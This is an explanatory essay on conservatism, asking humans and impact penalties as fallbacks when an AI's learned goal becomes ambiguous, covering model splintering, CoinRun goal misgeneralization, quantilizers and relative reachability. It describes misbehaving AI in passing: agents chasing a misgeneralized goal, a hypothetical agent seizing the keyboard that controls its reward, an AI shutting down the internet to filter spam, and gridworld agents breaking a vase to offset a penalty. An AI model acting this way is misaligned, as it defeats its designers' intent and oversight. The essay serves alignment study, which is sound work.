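# Conservatism and low impact as fallbacks when an AI's concepts become ambiguous

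## How a concept learned in training becomes ambiguous in new situations

An AI system that learns from examples gets its goal from a limited set of situations. In a new kind of situation, several interpretations of that goal may fit all the training examples but require different actions. Conservatism and low impact are two proposals for how the system might behave while the goal remains ambiguous. Much of the thinking about both comes from Stuart Armstrong, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later at the company Aligned AI.

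A small, well-studied case comes from CoinRun, a platform game in the style of Mario. The agent (the program that plays) starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on the game by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which an algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more of a number called the reward. Reaching the coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave any. In every training level the coin was at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers then moved it to random spots, the agents still dodged obstacles competently but generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

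The rule that gives 10 for a coin is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action. The AI tries to make that number as large as possible. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" are different reward functions, but they gave the same rewards in every training level, so the data didn't favour either one. Both are candidate rewards, meaning reward functions that fit the training data. The two candidates give different rewards only in the levels with a moved coin, which are out of distribution, meaning unlike the ones in training.

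In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 training levels and 50,000 test levels. Their standard agent got the moved coin 59.13% of the time, only slightly more often than a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that only moved right, with random jumps, which got it 55.50% of the time. They attributed the difference to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents missed the coin a little less often than an agent that couldn't see it, so the coin may have influenced them weakly.

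Even "reach the right" is too coarse a description of what the agents learned. Each had an actor, which picks actions, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it got there. So at least three things had coincided in training: the coin, the wall and rightward movement.

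In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents learned to follow the coin anywhere in the level after training with coins spread over only the rightmost fifth. Varying the training levels this way works when the designers know in advance which features will stop occurring together, but Armstrong's work is mostly about cases where they don't.

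### Model splintering

Armstrong named the general problem "model splintering" in a 2020 essay of that title. On this view, most of our concepts are labels for features that usually occur together. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) uses death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because permanent unresponsiveness and decay of the brain reliably followed. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart transplant surgeons. Medicine has separated these features, so the old label no longer clearly applies.

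Armstrong's formal version starts with a model, written M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, properties the model can describe, such as the pressure of a gas or the momentum of a particle. E is the set of environments, the combinations of feature values for which the model more or less holds. Q is a probability distribution that connects the features, so knowing some lets one predict others. For an ideal gas, F contains pressure, volume, temperature and amount of substance, Q is the ideal gas law, and E covers the ordinary conditions in which that law works.

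A refinement is a new model, M′ = {F′, E′, Q′}, that covers everything the old one covered at least as well. It can add features, environments or both. A map q takes each environment in E′₀, a subset of E′, to the old environment it corresponds to, and every old environment must have at least one counterpart in E′₀. For example, the van der Waals equations refine the ideal gas law. They add a feature, the volume that the gas's own molecules take up, so that "a litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure" divides into a litre of nitrogen, a litre of oxygen and so on. Here q drops the extra feature. To check that the new model is at least as good, one carries its probabilities back through q and compares them with Q.

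Now give the AI a reward function R on the old model. A refactoring of R is a reward function R′ on the new model that agrees with R wherever R applied:

R′(e) = R(q(e)) for every environment e in E′₀.

The condition does not constrain R′ outside E′₀. Reward splintering happens when several natural refactorings of the same reward disagree there.

### Rubes and bleggs

Armstrong works this through on an example that he takes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Rubes are smooth red cubes that stay dark at night. Bleggs are furred blue eggs that glow. Suppose the AI's first model has only colour and texture as features, and its reward is the number of red objects. It then refines the model by adding shape and glow. Counting red objects is still a refactoring of the reward, but so is counting smooth objects, or cubes, or dark objects, and so is any weighted sum

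α·red + β·smooth + γ·cube + δ·dark, with α + β + γ + δ = 1.

The weights can even be negative. One of Armstrong's formulas, cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red, subtracts for red even though rubes are red, yet it still gives every rube 1 and every blegg 0. This causes no problem while the world contains only rubes and bleggs, so new features don't splinter a reward by themselves. Even if the AI can see only an object's colour, it can use Q to infer from "red" that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, and the formula still gives the right answer.

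Then a red furred cube turns up, dark like a rube.

| Candidate reward | Rube | Blegg | Red furred cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| smooth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cube | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red | 1 | 0 | ½ |

All four have a perfect record on the old objects, and that record cannot settle what the new one is worth.

The definition requires refactorings to be *natural* because otherwise every refinement would splinter the reward. For example, a reward could count every red object except one ordinary new rube. This reward matches the old one wherever the old one applied, but now differs from a reward that counts every red object. Armstrong therefore admits only refactorings that approximately equal the old reward where it applied and that can be defined simply in terms of the new features. A refinement splinters the reward if two of these refactorings are not approximately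 equal.

Armstrong admits that "simple", "natural" and "approximately equal" are still informal, and calls them "weaselly terms". Simplicity might mean the length of the shortest program, but that length depends on the features used to write it. A rule that is short in terms of temperature may be long in terms of divergence from a standard temperature. A reader of the essay raised a more practical objection. Suppose the factory manager keeps one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but a preference for natural rules would exclude such an arbitrary-looking exception. The objection seems right, and it means that the correct reading may not be among the candidates if the AI's features leave out whatever makes the exception sensible.

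"Approximately" also requires a tolerance, and with a tolerance the question becomes how much a reward has splintered. One furred cube among a billion rubes hardly matters to a robot that sorts by the truckload. Armstrong later proposed a measure. Give each candidate reward r a weight f(r), higher when r is simple and close to the labelled training data, and let m(r) be the best expected score on r that any policy could achieve. The degree of splintering is then

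Σ f(r)·m(r) − m(Σ f(r)·r).

The sum on the left adds up what the AI could get by pursuing each candidate separately. The subtracted term is the most that one policy could get from the weighted mixture. Suppose there are two candidates with weight ½ each. If a single policy can score 1 on both, the measure is 1 − 1 = 0. If the AI can score 1 on either but only by scoring 0 on the other, it is 1 − ½ = ½. An ordinary CoinRun level gives 0, since one run reaches both the coin and the wall. But a level with a moved coin could also give a value near 0, if the game let the agent pick up the coin and carry on to the right. The measure therefore tracks how much the AI stands to lose from the ambiguity, which can be little even when the reward is thoroughly ambiguous.

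The order in which an AI's model is refined can also hide an ambiguity. Imagine an AI that registers only colour and learns to count red objects from a training set in which they are all cubes. In a wider world, it goes on counting red objects without ambiguity, since colour is its only feature. When it later acquires shape as a feature, "count red objects" again carries over cleanly. The AI therefore settles on redness without detecting any ambiguity, although its training never established whether the reward was for redness or for cubes. Armstrong's remedy is to compare each new model directly with the one from training rather than with the model immediately before it.

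### In the world or in the model?

One commenter on the 2020 essay thought that Armstrong had conflated going out of distribution, which happens to an agent, with splintering, which a learning system does to its own model. For example, a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs will learn to go by colour. If it is then shown a white cat, it is badly out of distribution, but its features and probabilities are the same as before and nobody has refined anything.

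Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one situation may well carry over to the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention, because one can deal with an unfamiliar environment by improving the environment or building a detector, while a risky change of model calls for safeguards in the learning system. Both agreed that the remedies look similar once the problem has occurred. Armstrong was mainly interested in remedies the agent could apply itself, preferably without anyone switching it off.

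Armstrong's formalism can handle the white cat, because a refinement may enlarge E and leave F unchanged. One of his own examples is the move from training to a broader test environment. The remaining objection is that somebody has to do the refining. The standard CoinRun agent never compared an old model with a new one, and it had no list of candidate rewards to check for conflicts. It just followed a policy that moved it to the right. The formalism adequately describes this failure, but an agent needs extra machinery to notice such a failure in its own behavior.

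Armstrong himself has doubts about the mathematics. In a talk called *“Generalised” models*, he listed among its weaknesses that transitions between models, which the theory is meant to describe, are "not so easy to understand". In a September 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that he did not know whether the formalism was useful except as a thinking tool. He did defend its breadth, placing a car in a new colour and a revolution in physics on one continuum that runs from trivial extensions of an old concept to cases where no extension is clear.

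### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong calls the repair "concept extrapolation", which means extending a concept sensibly from the situations in which the AI learned it to new ones. In a post, he and Rebecca Gorman, a colleague at Aligned AI, reserve "value extrapolation" for cases where the concept is a goal, a preference or a reward function. Splintering overlaps heavily with what machine learning researchers call underspecification, where many models fit the same data about equally well. Armstrong adds a focus on the moment when their outputs start to differ, because that is when an AI should change its behaviour.

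*Different perspectives on concept extrapolation*, a 2022 post, collects explanations of the idea for people from different backgrounds, drawn from conversations at EAGx Oxford, an effective altruism conference. For readers worried about existential risk, it describes a superintelligence trained on videos of happy humans. Both "make humans happy" and "make videos of happy humans" fit that training data. For machine learning engineers, it describes a medical classifier that was meant to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but had learned to detect chest drains, which are the treatment for collapsed lungs.

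The post divides the work into generating possible extrapolations and then choosing among them. Armstrong concentrates on generating them, partly because that has to come first. In the AXRP interview, he said that most of the problem is solved once the right extrapolation is among the candidates. But it is not obvious how to generate the right one. He described a task with two images, a zero above a zero and a one above a one. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every stroke would distinguish the images just as well. Which features are worth treating as separate depends on what the AI sees later. If it sees many zeros above ones, the top and bottom digits become the natural candidates.

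Some evidence suggests that a program can identify the different goals consistent with its training. Armstrong and colleagues (2023) let an agent explore 50 CoinRun levels with moved coins and no reward information. Their algorithm produced two hypotheses, one corresponding to going right and the other to getting the coin. However, the algorithm is proprietary, and CoinRun is a game in which everyone already knew the two sensible answers.

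Armstrong expects that for some concepts, such as liberty, no candidate extrapolation will be unambiguously correct. An AI in that position still has to act. It can be conservative and choose actions that are acceptable under all or most of its candidate rewards, for instance by maximising a mixture of them. It can ask a human which candidate is right. Or it can keep its effect on the world small, under an impact penalty that reduces its reward as its effect grows.

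## Acting conservatively, or asking, when candidate goals disagree

An AI that always hedges between interpretations of its goal will usually do worse on the correct interpretation than one that simply pursues it. An AI therefore needs some way to tell when caution is worth the loss in performance.

### When to be cautious

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, a well-known design from 2016, has an adjustable level of caution. It starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take in the same position. It ranks these actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction q (measured by base probability), and picks one at random from that fraction in proportion to the base probabilities. With q = 1 it copies the base distribution. As q approaches 0 it becomes an ordinary maximiser, which always takes the top-ranked action.

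Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter designed a pessimistic agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). It holds many world-models, each a hypothesis about how the environment behaves and gives out reward. At every step, it collects the most probable models until their probabilities add up to at least β, a number between 0 and 1. It values each plan at the lowest expected reward that any of the collected models predicts, and chooses the plan with the highest value. A higher β includes more models, which makes the agent more pessimistic. The agent hands the decision to a human mentor when it estimates that the mentor would do sufficiently better than the worst-case value of its own plan.

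Suppose such an agent is unsure whether its reward depends on how satisfied the operators are or on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An agent that gave enough weight to the keyboard hypothesis might try to seize the keyboard. A pessimist that keeps both hypotheses expects little reward from that plan, because the operators would be unhappy with it.

In *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?*, Armstrong objects that there is no principled way to set q or β. Behaviour at the extremes is clear enough, but the useful settings lie somewhere in between. In one possible world, the true value of the outcome might collapse once q falls below some level, while in another the agent might do well only if q is below that level. If both worlds are possible, no single q is right. The best β may also change with the circumstances. In Armstrong's example, what a cautious AI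 should do when it finds an unexpected red button connected to nuclear weapons depends on whether the button starts a launch or cancels one.

The objection is a little too strong for quantilizers. Keeping only the best fraction q of the base distribution multiplies any action's probability by at most 1/q, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's expected harm. If the base actions cause 0.001 units of harm on average and people will accept 0.1, then q can safely be as low as 0.01. This lower limit is principled, but it requires an estimate of the base actions' average harm, which is hardest to get in a new situation, and it doesn't guarantee that the agent will achieve anything useful.

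The objection is stronger against pessimism. Cohen and Hutter proved that for events up to a given computational complexity, and for any small probability δ, some level of pessimism β gives the agent at least a 1 − δ chance of never being the first to cause such an event. They summarize this informally as "pessimists respect precedent". This is attractive because nobody has to define which events are bad. But the theorem only proves that a suitable β exists. More complex events need a higher β, and Cohen has said that an agent pessimistic enough to be safe might never become much better than its mentor. Cohen and Hutter also gave no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. Still, a pessimistic agent can respond sensibly to the red button by leaving it to the mentor, provided that the mentor is available and knows what the button does.

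*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* describes a more recent method that lets the user set a target for harm, which is much easier to reason about than β. Weaker but trusted overseers, which can be small models or simple rules, assess each action that a stronger AI proposes, and an algorithm blocks actions once enough concern accumulates. But the overseers still have to recognise harm, and "harm" can become ambiguous like any other concept.

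In his 2020 essay on model splintering, Armstrong proposes that an AI should become conservative when its reward splinters, meaning that natural extensions of the reward disagree, and very conservative when it splinters a lot. The AI could still act freely in familiar situations. He thinks idealised reasoners would not recognise when to become conservative. When an ideal Bayesian agent moves from classical physics to quantum mechanics, it shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation, and nothing in its algorithm marks this shift as unusual.

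The rule is a better guide to when an AI should be conservative than to how conservative it should be. Even with a number for the degree of splintering, somebody has to decide how much reward the AI should give up for each unit of it. The rule also doesn't cover the red button, where the goal of preventing a nuclear war is clear but the AI doesn't know how the button is wired. An AI that followed Armstrong's rule would still need some ordinary way of handling risk.

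### Combining the candidates

Once the AI has decided to be conservative, it needs a way to combine its candidate rewards. For the superintelligence trained on videos of happy humans, Armstrong suggested in 2022 that it could maximise

R = log(R1) + log(R2),

where R1 is "make humans happy" and R2 is "make videos of happy humans". Logarithms give diminishing returns, so a large gain on one candidate can't easily make up for a near-total loss on the other. He expected the result to be a lot of videos, but also a lot of happy humans.

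Suppose an AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce either one happy human or ten videos. If it uses x units on humans, then R1 = x and R2 = 10(100 − x). The plain sum R1 + R2 equals 1,000 − 9x, which is largest at x = 0, so the AI makes 1,000 videos and no happy humans. The log mix, log R1 + log R2, is largest where 1/x = 1/(100 − x), at x = 50, which gives 50 happy humans and 500 videos. A third rule, maximising the lower of the two rewards, makes them equal at about 91 each.

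All three results depend on choices that look like bookkeeping. The table gives new happy humans first and videos second.

| Rule | Original case | Videos counted in hundreds | 100 people already happy, and counted in R1 | Extra candidate that also counts videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 0 and 1,000 | 100 and 0 | 0 and 1,000 | 0 and 1,000 |
| Log mix | 50 and 500 | 50 and 500 | 0 and 1,000 | 33 and 667 |
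| Minimum | 91 and 91 | 9 and 909 | 82 and 182 | 91 and 91 |

The log mix is the only rule that doesn't depend on units, because dividing a reward by 100 subtracts a constant from its logarithm. This is an advantage because there is no obvious exchange rate between videos and happy people. But the rule is sensitive to where zero is set. If R1 includes 100 people who were already happy, the AI gains proportionally more from videos, so it makes nobody else happy. One could count only the happiness that the AI adds, but that requires estimating what would have happened without it. The logarithm is also undefined for negative rewards, and it falls without limit as a reward approaches zero.

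Armstrong expects many more than two candidates, falling roughly into those about the video feed and those about the people in it. If the AI generates more of the video kind, the log mix shifts towards videos. Weighting each group equally would fix this, but somebody would have to decide what counts as a group. Duplicates don't affect the minimum, but a single absurd candidate can. If no plan scores above zero on that candidate, the minimum can't rank any useful plan above doing nothing.

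All three rules also pose a practical difficulty because they combine rewards, whereas a standard reinforcement learner such as the CoinRun agent mostly learns a policy. Armstrong thought policies are easier to learn and rewards are easier to mix, and he wasn't sure which algorithm would work best.

### Average or worst case?

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong argues against maximising the minimum across candidate goals and favours a Bayesian average, which weights each candidate by its probability. (Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise for it.) For example, there might be 1,024 variables, any of which could be necessary for a good world, when only one actually is. If one variable fails, the average falls by about a thousandth, but the minimum counts the failure as total, as if all 1,024 were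 necessary. If one has already failed, an AI that maximises the minimum would sacrifice nearly everything else of value for a tiny chance of restoring it.

Armstrong claims more generally, though he admits he hasn't fully proved it, that an average can do at least as well as any other rule. Any good reason to prefer the minimum must describe some danger, and one can estimate how bad that danger is and include it in the average. In the video example, a plain average of R1 and R2 favours the same plan as the sum, so it produces no happy humans. Armstrong's average avoids such results only if the candidates already treat a world without happy people as a disaster.

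An older experiment provides some evidence for using the minimum. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had a robot treat the reward function it was given as evidence about what its designer wanted. The robot considered all the true rewards that could have led the designer to write that function for the training environment. They then tested it in a simple simulated world containing lava, which had never appeared in training. The robot could infer only that lava's value was uncertain, with an expected value of 0, so planning by the average gave it no reason to stay away. When it planned for the worst plausible reward, it avoided the lava. Armstrong acknowledged in 2020 that his own rule was very similar, though he emphasized uncertainty about the features more.

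Armstrong could reply that an unfamiliar surface is more likely to destroy a robot than to help it, and that a good average would account for this. That is true of lava, but somebody would have to think of it beforehand, whereas the minimum worked without that foresight. However, the same robot would also avoid a harmless surface it hadn't seen before, such as carpet.

One reader of Armstrong's post gave an example where planning for the worst case is clearly right. A vehicle has to cross ground that an enemy has mined. The enemy will place the mines where the vehicle is likely to hit them, so it would be a mistake to treat all layouts as equally likely. Armstrong's argument is most convincing when nothing is selecting for the AI's errors. But a powerful AI's own search for high-scoring plans may select for them, by finding plans that score well because a candidate goal is wrong.

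Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, applies a similar choice inside a single mind in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. In the architecture he describes, a plan consists of many familiar pieces, each with its own predicted reward. The AI could value the whole plan at the maximum, mean or minimum of these predictions. If it used the minimum, one low prediction would be enough to give the whole plan a low value. A plan to fill the universe with matter optimised for pleasure would then fail if it looked terrible according to any of the AI's learned values, even if it looked excellent according to others. The AI wouldn't need an explicit list of candidate rewards.

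Byrnes recognises that this brings back the problem of calibration. If the veto is too sensitive, the AI does nothing, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the AI misses important conflicts. Paralysis is fairly safe except in emergencies, but Byrnes worries that developers would respond by turning the caution down until the AI became useful, without knowing whether the remaining caution was enough.

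Combining candidates can't help if the right one is missing. Suppose people want to be happy in lives they have chosen. Neither R1 nor R2 distinguishes this from people being kept happy by drugs, so no mixture of the two can. Armstrong similarly argues that if an AI's target mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two variables will make it care about human happiness. He gives this as his reason for working on model splintering, since he wants an AI that can add variables to its goal as it learns more.

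### Asking a human

The simplest example of asking involves the X-ray classifier from the 2022 post, which had learned to detect chest drains and so was finding patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. Armstrong would like such a system to produce separate detectors for collapsed lungs and chest drains, then ask its programmers which one they want. To ask, it would only need to show a radiologist an X-ray of a collapsed lung with no drain, and the radiologist could answer with one label. Human answers are slow and expensive compared with computation, so he proposes asking when the reward splinters, which is also when the AI should become conservative.

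The radiologist can answer because the preference already exists and the training data merely failed to express it. Armstrong distinguishes this from preferences that are undefined. His example, from his slides, is a Croatian communist in the 1980s who was also a Yugoslav nationalist. Such a person could feel all these loyalties strongly and not have to rank them until Yugoslavia broke up. If an interviewer had asked in 1985 which loyalty mattered most, the person would probably have answered, but might have made the answer up on the spot and given a different one if the question had been worded differently.

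If people have no preference about a situation, the AI can't discover one by asking them more questions. It may have to help them form one, remain conservative, or avoid the situation. Armstrong points out, for example, that we don't need to settle the ethics of a race engineered to want slavery if nobody ever creates one.

Byrnes raised a harder problem in the comments on the 2022 post. He was cautiously optimistic that an AI could generate several hypotheses and detect when they conflict, but much more confused about what should happen next. An image classifier can show someone a picture, but an advanced AI might find that one inscrutably complicated concept in its world-model no longer matches another, and Byrnes didn't know how to write code that would turn this into a question for a human.

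He has considered a few ways round the problem. A simple monitor could halt the AI and print its internal activations for the programmers to interpret, but he doubts they would have the tools or the staff to keep up. Another idea is to pause the AI and suppress one side of the conflict to see what thought results, then rewind and suppress the other side. The programmers would choose the thought they preferred, and the AI would learn from the choice. They would still have to read the AI's thoughts, though the AI wouldn't have to phrase a question.

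A third possibility is to make the AI want to find out what the human wants, so that it applies its full intelligence to asking well. Byrnes objects that asking then stops being an independent safeguard, because "seek clarification" becomes another learned goal with its own ambiguous cases. For example, the supervisor might be drunk, or the AI might ask a leading question. If the AI's motivation is wrong, its motivation to ask may be wrong too. Researchers disagree about whether a disposition to defer to humans would correct its own errors.

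### Evidence from experiments

Asking which candidate is right only works if the AI has generated the right one, and image classifiers provide some evidence that this is possible. *Diversify and Disambiguate*, a 2022 paper by Yoonho Lee and colleagues, discusses a training set in which all the cows stand on grass and all the camels on sand. Their method trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled images but differ as much as possible on unlabelled ones. Ideally, one learns to separate cows from camels and another grass from sand. A few more labels then determine which to use.

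Armstrong described a similar benchmark, HappyFaces, on AXRP. The training images show smiling people with the word "happy" written across them and unsmiling people with the word "sad". In later images the words and expressions no longer match, and the system has to produce separate candidates for what its labels meant. Aligned AI later extended this from images to an agent in the game CoinRun, where an algorithm recovered both "get the coin" and "go right".

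In each case the researchers knew beforehand which two features they hoped to recover, so these experiments offer little evidence about goals for which nobody has a list of sensible interpretations.

An agent may fail to ask even when told to. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, trained small language models to act as office assistants that handle email, calendars and contacts. Some of the test tasks used a first name that could refer to more than one contact. The agent had to ask which person the user meant before changing anything, and a lucky guess counted as a failure. The system prompt told the agents to ask when required information was missing, and a scripted user was ready to answer, but none of the trained variants learned to ask on these tasks.

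The models did learn other kinds of caution. On the same set of harder tasks, training cut safety violations, such as deleting something without confirmation, from 0.15 per task to 0.003. The training material included examples of asking for missing information, and some variants were also trained on pairs that contrasted asking with guessing. But the ambiguous names appeared only in the test. Kovalenko and Redchych found more generally that what a model learns from good examples depends on the cue in those examples. For instance, learning to decline a request when the necessary tool was absent didn't teach a model to decline an off-topic request.

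The models had at most about 4 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. But it shows that "ask when the instruction is ambiguous" can fail in the same way as "get the coin". The agents had learned to ask in the situations where training called for it, and they didn't ask when they met a new kind of ambiguity.

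## Measuring and penalising an AI's impact on the world

Unlike mixing candidate goals or asking about them, an impact penalty doesn't require the right goal to be among the candidates. It leaves the AI's goal as it is, mistakes included, and limits how much the AI changes the world while pursuing it. This approach rests on the assumptions that a wrong goal does most of its harm through large changes, and that people can judge the size of a change more easily than its value. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, points out that Gandhi and Hitler would have agreed that invading Poland was impactful, whatever they thought of the result. Overestimating impact also does fairly little harm, since the AI mostly gets less done.

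### Comparison with a world without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider a powerful AI with the goal of filtering spam from an email account. It could achieve this by shutting down the internet. They propose the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u scores the AI on its task, R is the impact penalty and μ is the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact by an even larger score.

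Their baseline for R is the world in which the AI is never switched on. They imagine that the AI starts only if a signal gets through a wire, with a tiny chance that something blocks it. X is the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X is the event that it doesn't. The AI predicts the future given X and given ¬X, and R measures how far the two predictions differ.

Almost every atom will be somewhere else in the two futures, so the comparison has to ignore most details. In the version that Armstrong and Levinstein call "twenty billion questions", designers choose an enormous and varied list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the full list of values in a world w, then

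R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|.

The list can include things nobody cares about, such as Io. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without changing the probability of something on the list. Using probabilities also avoids penalising the AI for accidents. Suppose it serves apricots for breakfast to a capricious voter, who then swings a very close election because of them. The effect is large, but the AI couldn't have predicted it, so its two forecasts hardly differ.

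Taken literally, the formula has a flaw. Suppose a thousand combinations of values are equally likely without the AI, and a completely different thousand are equally likely with it. No single probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001 even though the two futures have nothing in common. With billions of variables, each combination is far less likely. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that "softer" versions of the maximum might work. Adding up the differences would fix this case. Naiff and Goel's restatement avoids the problem by comparing the values of the variables.

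A low-impact AI also has to be allowed to do something useful. In one of Armstrong and Levinstein's suggestions, an AI picks one stock out of a thousand, and a random picker replaces it if it is off. They would compare only futures in which somebody announces that the chosen stock beat all the others. A random pick has a 1 in 1,000 chance of this, so they would be comparing the AI's world with one where people got lucky. The AI can make the lucky outcome much more likely without penalty, but it is penalised if the world differs from the lucky one in other ways.

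### Why lowering μ can be dangerous

Armstrong and Levinstein warn that designers could miss the safe range for μ if they use the obvious method, which is to start with a value so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI becomes useful. Even after a million harmless steps, the next one could skip the safe range altogether.

Lowering μ in smaller steps doesn't always help. Suppose an AI can do nothing (u = 0, R = 0), carry out a modest plan (u = 0.4, R = 0.5) or carry out a drastic one (u = 1, R = 1). The drastic plan becomes better than doing nothing once μ falls below 1. The modest plan becomes better than doing nothing only once μ falls below 0.8, but the drastic plan is still better than the modest one there, so no value of μ makes the AI choose the modest plan.

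The limit on u helps here if a score near the maximum is easy to get. If the modest plan scored 0.95, the AI would choose it for any μ between 0.1 and 1.9. But Armstrong and Levinstein suspect that some tasks have no safe range of μ. If people can see that the AI did anything, the news might affect economic policy or the future development of AI, and the AI might predict this.

### Baselines and deviation measures

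Victoria Krakovna and her colleagues at DeepMind made the idea testable on small reinforcement learning agents. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) splits an impact penalty into a baseline state s′ and a measure d of how far the actual state s deviates from it. At each step the agent receives its task reward minus β·d(s; s′), where β plays the role of μ.

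Their deviation measures use reachability, which is how easily the agent can get from one state to another:

reach(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N].

N is the number of steps from x to y, and the discount factor γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.99, a state three steps away has reachability 0.99³, or about 0.97. A state the agent can never reach has reachability 0. With γ = 1, reachability depends only on the chance of ever getting to the state.

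The simplest measure, unreachability, is 1 − reach(s; s′). It equals 1 after any irreversible change, large or small. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over the whole set S of possible states:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ over x in S of max(reach(s′; x) − reach(s; x), 0).

For example, a room with two breakable vases has four states, since each vase is either intact or broken. Suppose both are intact in the baseline state, from which the agent can reach all four states, and γ = 1. If the agent breaks one vase, it loses access to two of the four states, so the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only its current state, so the penalty is 0.75. Unreachability gives a penalty of 1 in both cases, so an agent that had broken one vase would have no reason to spare the other.

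The improvement is smaller than it looks, however. In a room with many vases, breaking k of them gives a penalty of 1 − 1/2^k. The first vase adds 0.5 to the penalty and the tenth adds about 0.001. An agent that must break a few things to do its task would have little reason to be careful with the rest. The formula also gives every state the same weight, although people care about some states much more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning weights from human feedback, which would make the measure depend on human values, something it was designed to avoid.

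### Sushi, vases and boxes

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues compared three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced, is the world as it would be if the agent had replaced only its latest action with a no-op, which means doing nothing for one step.

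They tested the combinations in gridworlds, tiny simulated environments made of squares, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry diner while the agent walks to a goal square. In Vase, the agent gets a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. In Box, a box blocks the agent's way. The agent can push it into a corner, where it is permanently stuck, or take a slightly longer path that leaves it movable. The table shows results with γ = 0.99.

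| Deviation measure | Baseline | Sushi | Vase | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Relative reachability | Starting state | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Inaction | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Stepwise inaction | Pass | Pass | Pass |

With the starting-state baseline, the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop a diner from eating it, which would have been an irreversible change from the starting state. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference. With the inaction baseline, the agent rescued the vase, collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, which is called offsetting. It did this because the vase would have broken without the agent, so every further step with an intact vase added to the penalty. An agent with no penalty did well on both Sushi and Vase, so the penalty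 caused these failures.

Stepwise inaction avoids both problems when combined with relative reachability or Turner's attainable utility measure. Relative reachability with the plain inaction baseline also avoids them if γ = 1. The agent then gets no penalty for moving the vase off the belt, because it could put the vase back, so it has no penalty to offset.

Stepwise inaction alone misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the new baseline also includes a broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare two simulated futures in which the agent does nothing further, one starting after its action and the other after a no-op. This requires a model of the environment, and they gave their agents a perfect one.

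They also tuned β separately for every penalty and environment, keeping whichever of eight values produced the best behaviour according to the designers' true preferences. A designer who could score behaviour that way in every situation wouldn't need an impact penalty. The tests therefore show that a good setting exists in these gridworlds, but they give little guidance on how to find one safely elsewhere.

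Krakovna and colleagues themselves raise another objection to stepwise inaction. If an AI is driving a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash. Compared with a crash, spilling coffee in the car isn't an additional side effect, so the AI gets no penalty for it. A baseline of following the road would be better, but is hard to define without reference to the task.

### Attainable utility preservation

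Turner's method measures impact using goals instead of states. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) observe that breaking a factory's equipment makes it harder to manufacture almost anything. An agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals may therefore also stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has specified it. The designers can then correct the reward function before the damage is permanent.

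In attainable utility preservation (AUP), the designer supplies some auxiliary reward functions. For each of these, Q_i(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect in the long run if it took action a in state s and then pursued only that auxiliary goal. Writing ∅ for the no-op,

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s).

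R is now the ordinary task reward, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Dividing by the scale makes the penalty the same whether the auxiliary rewards run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

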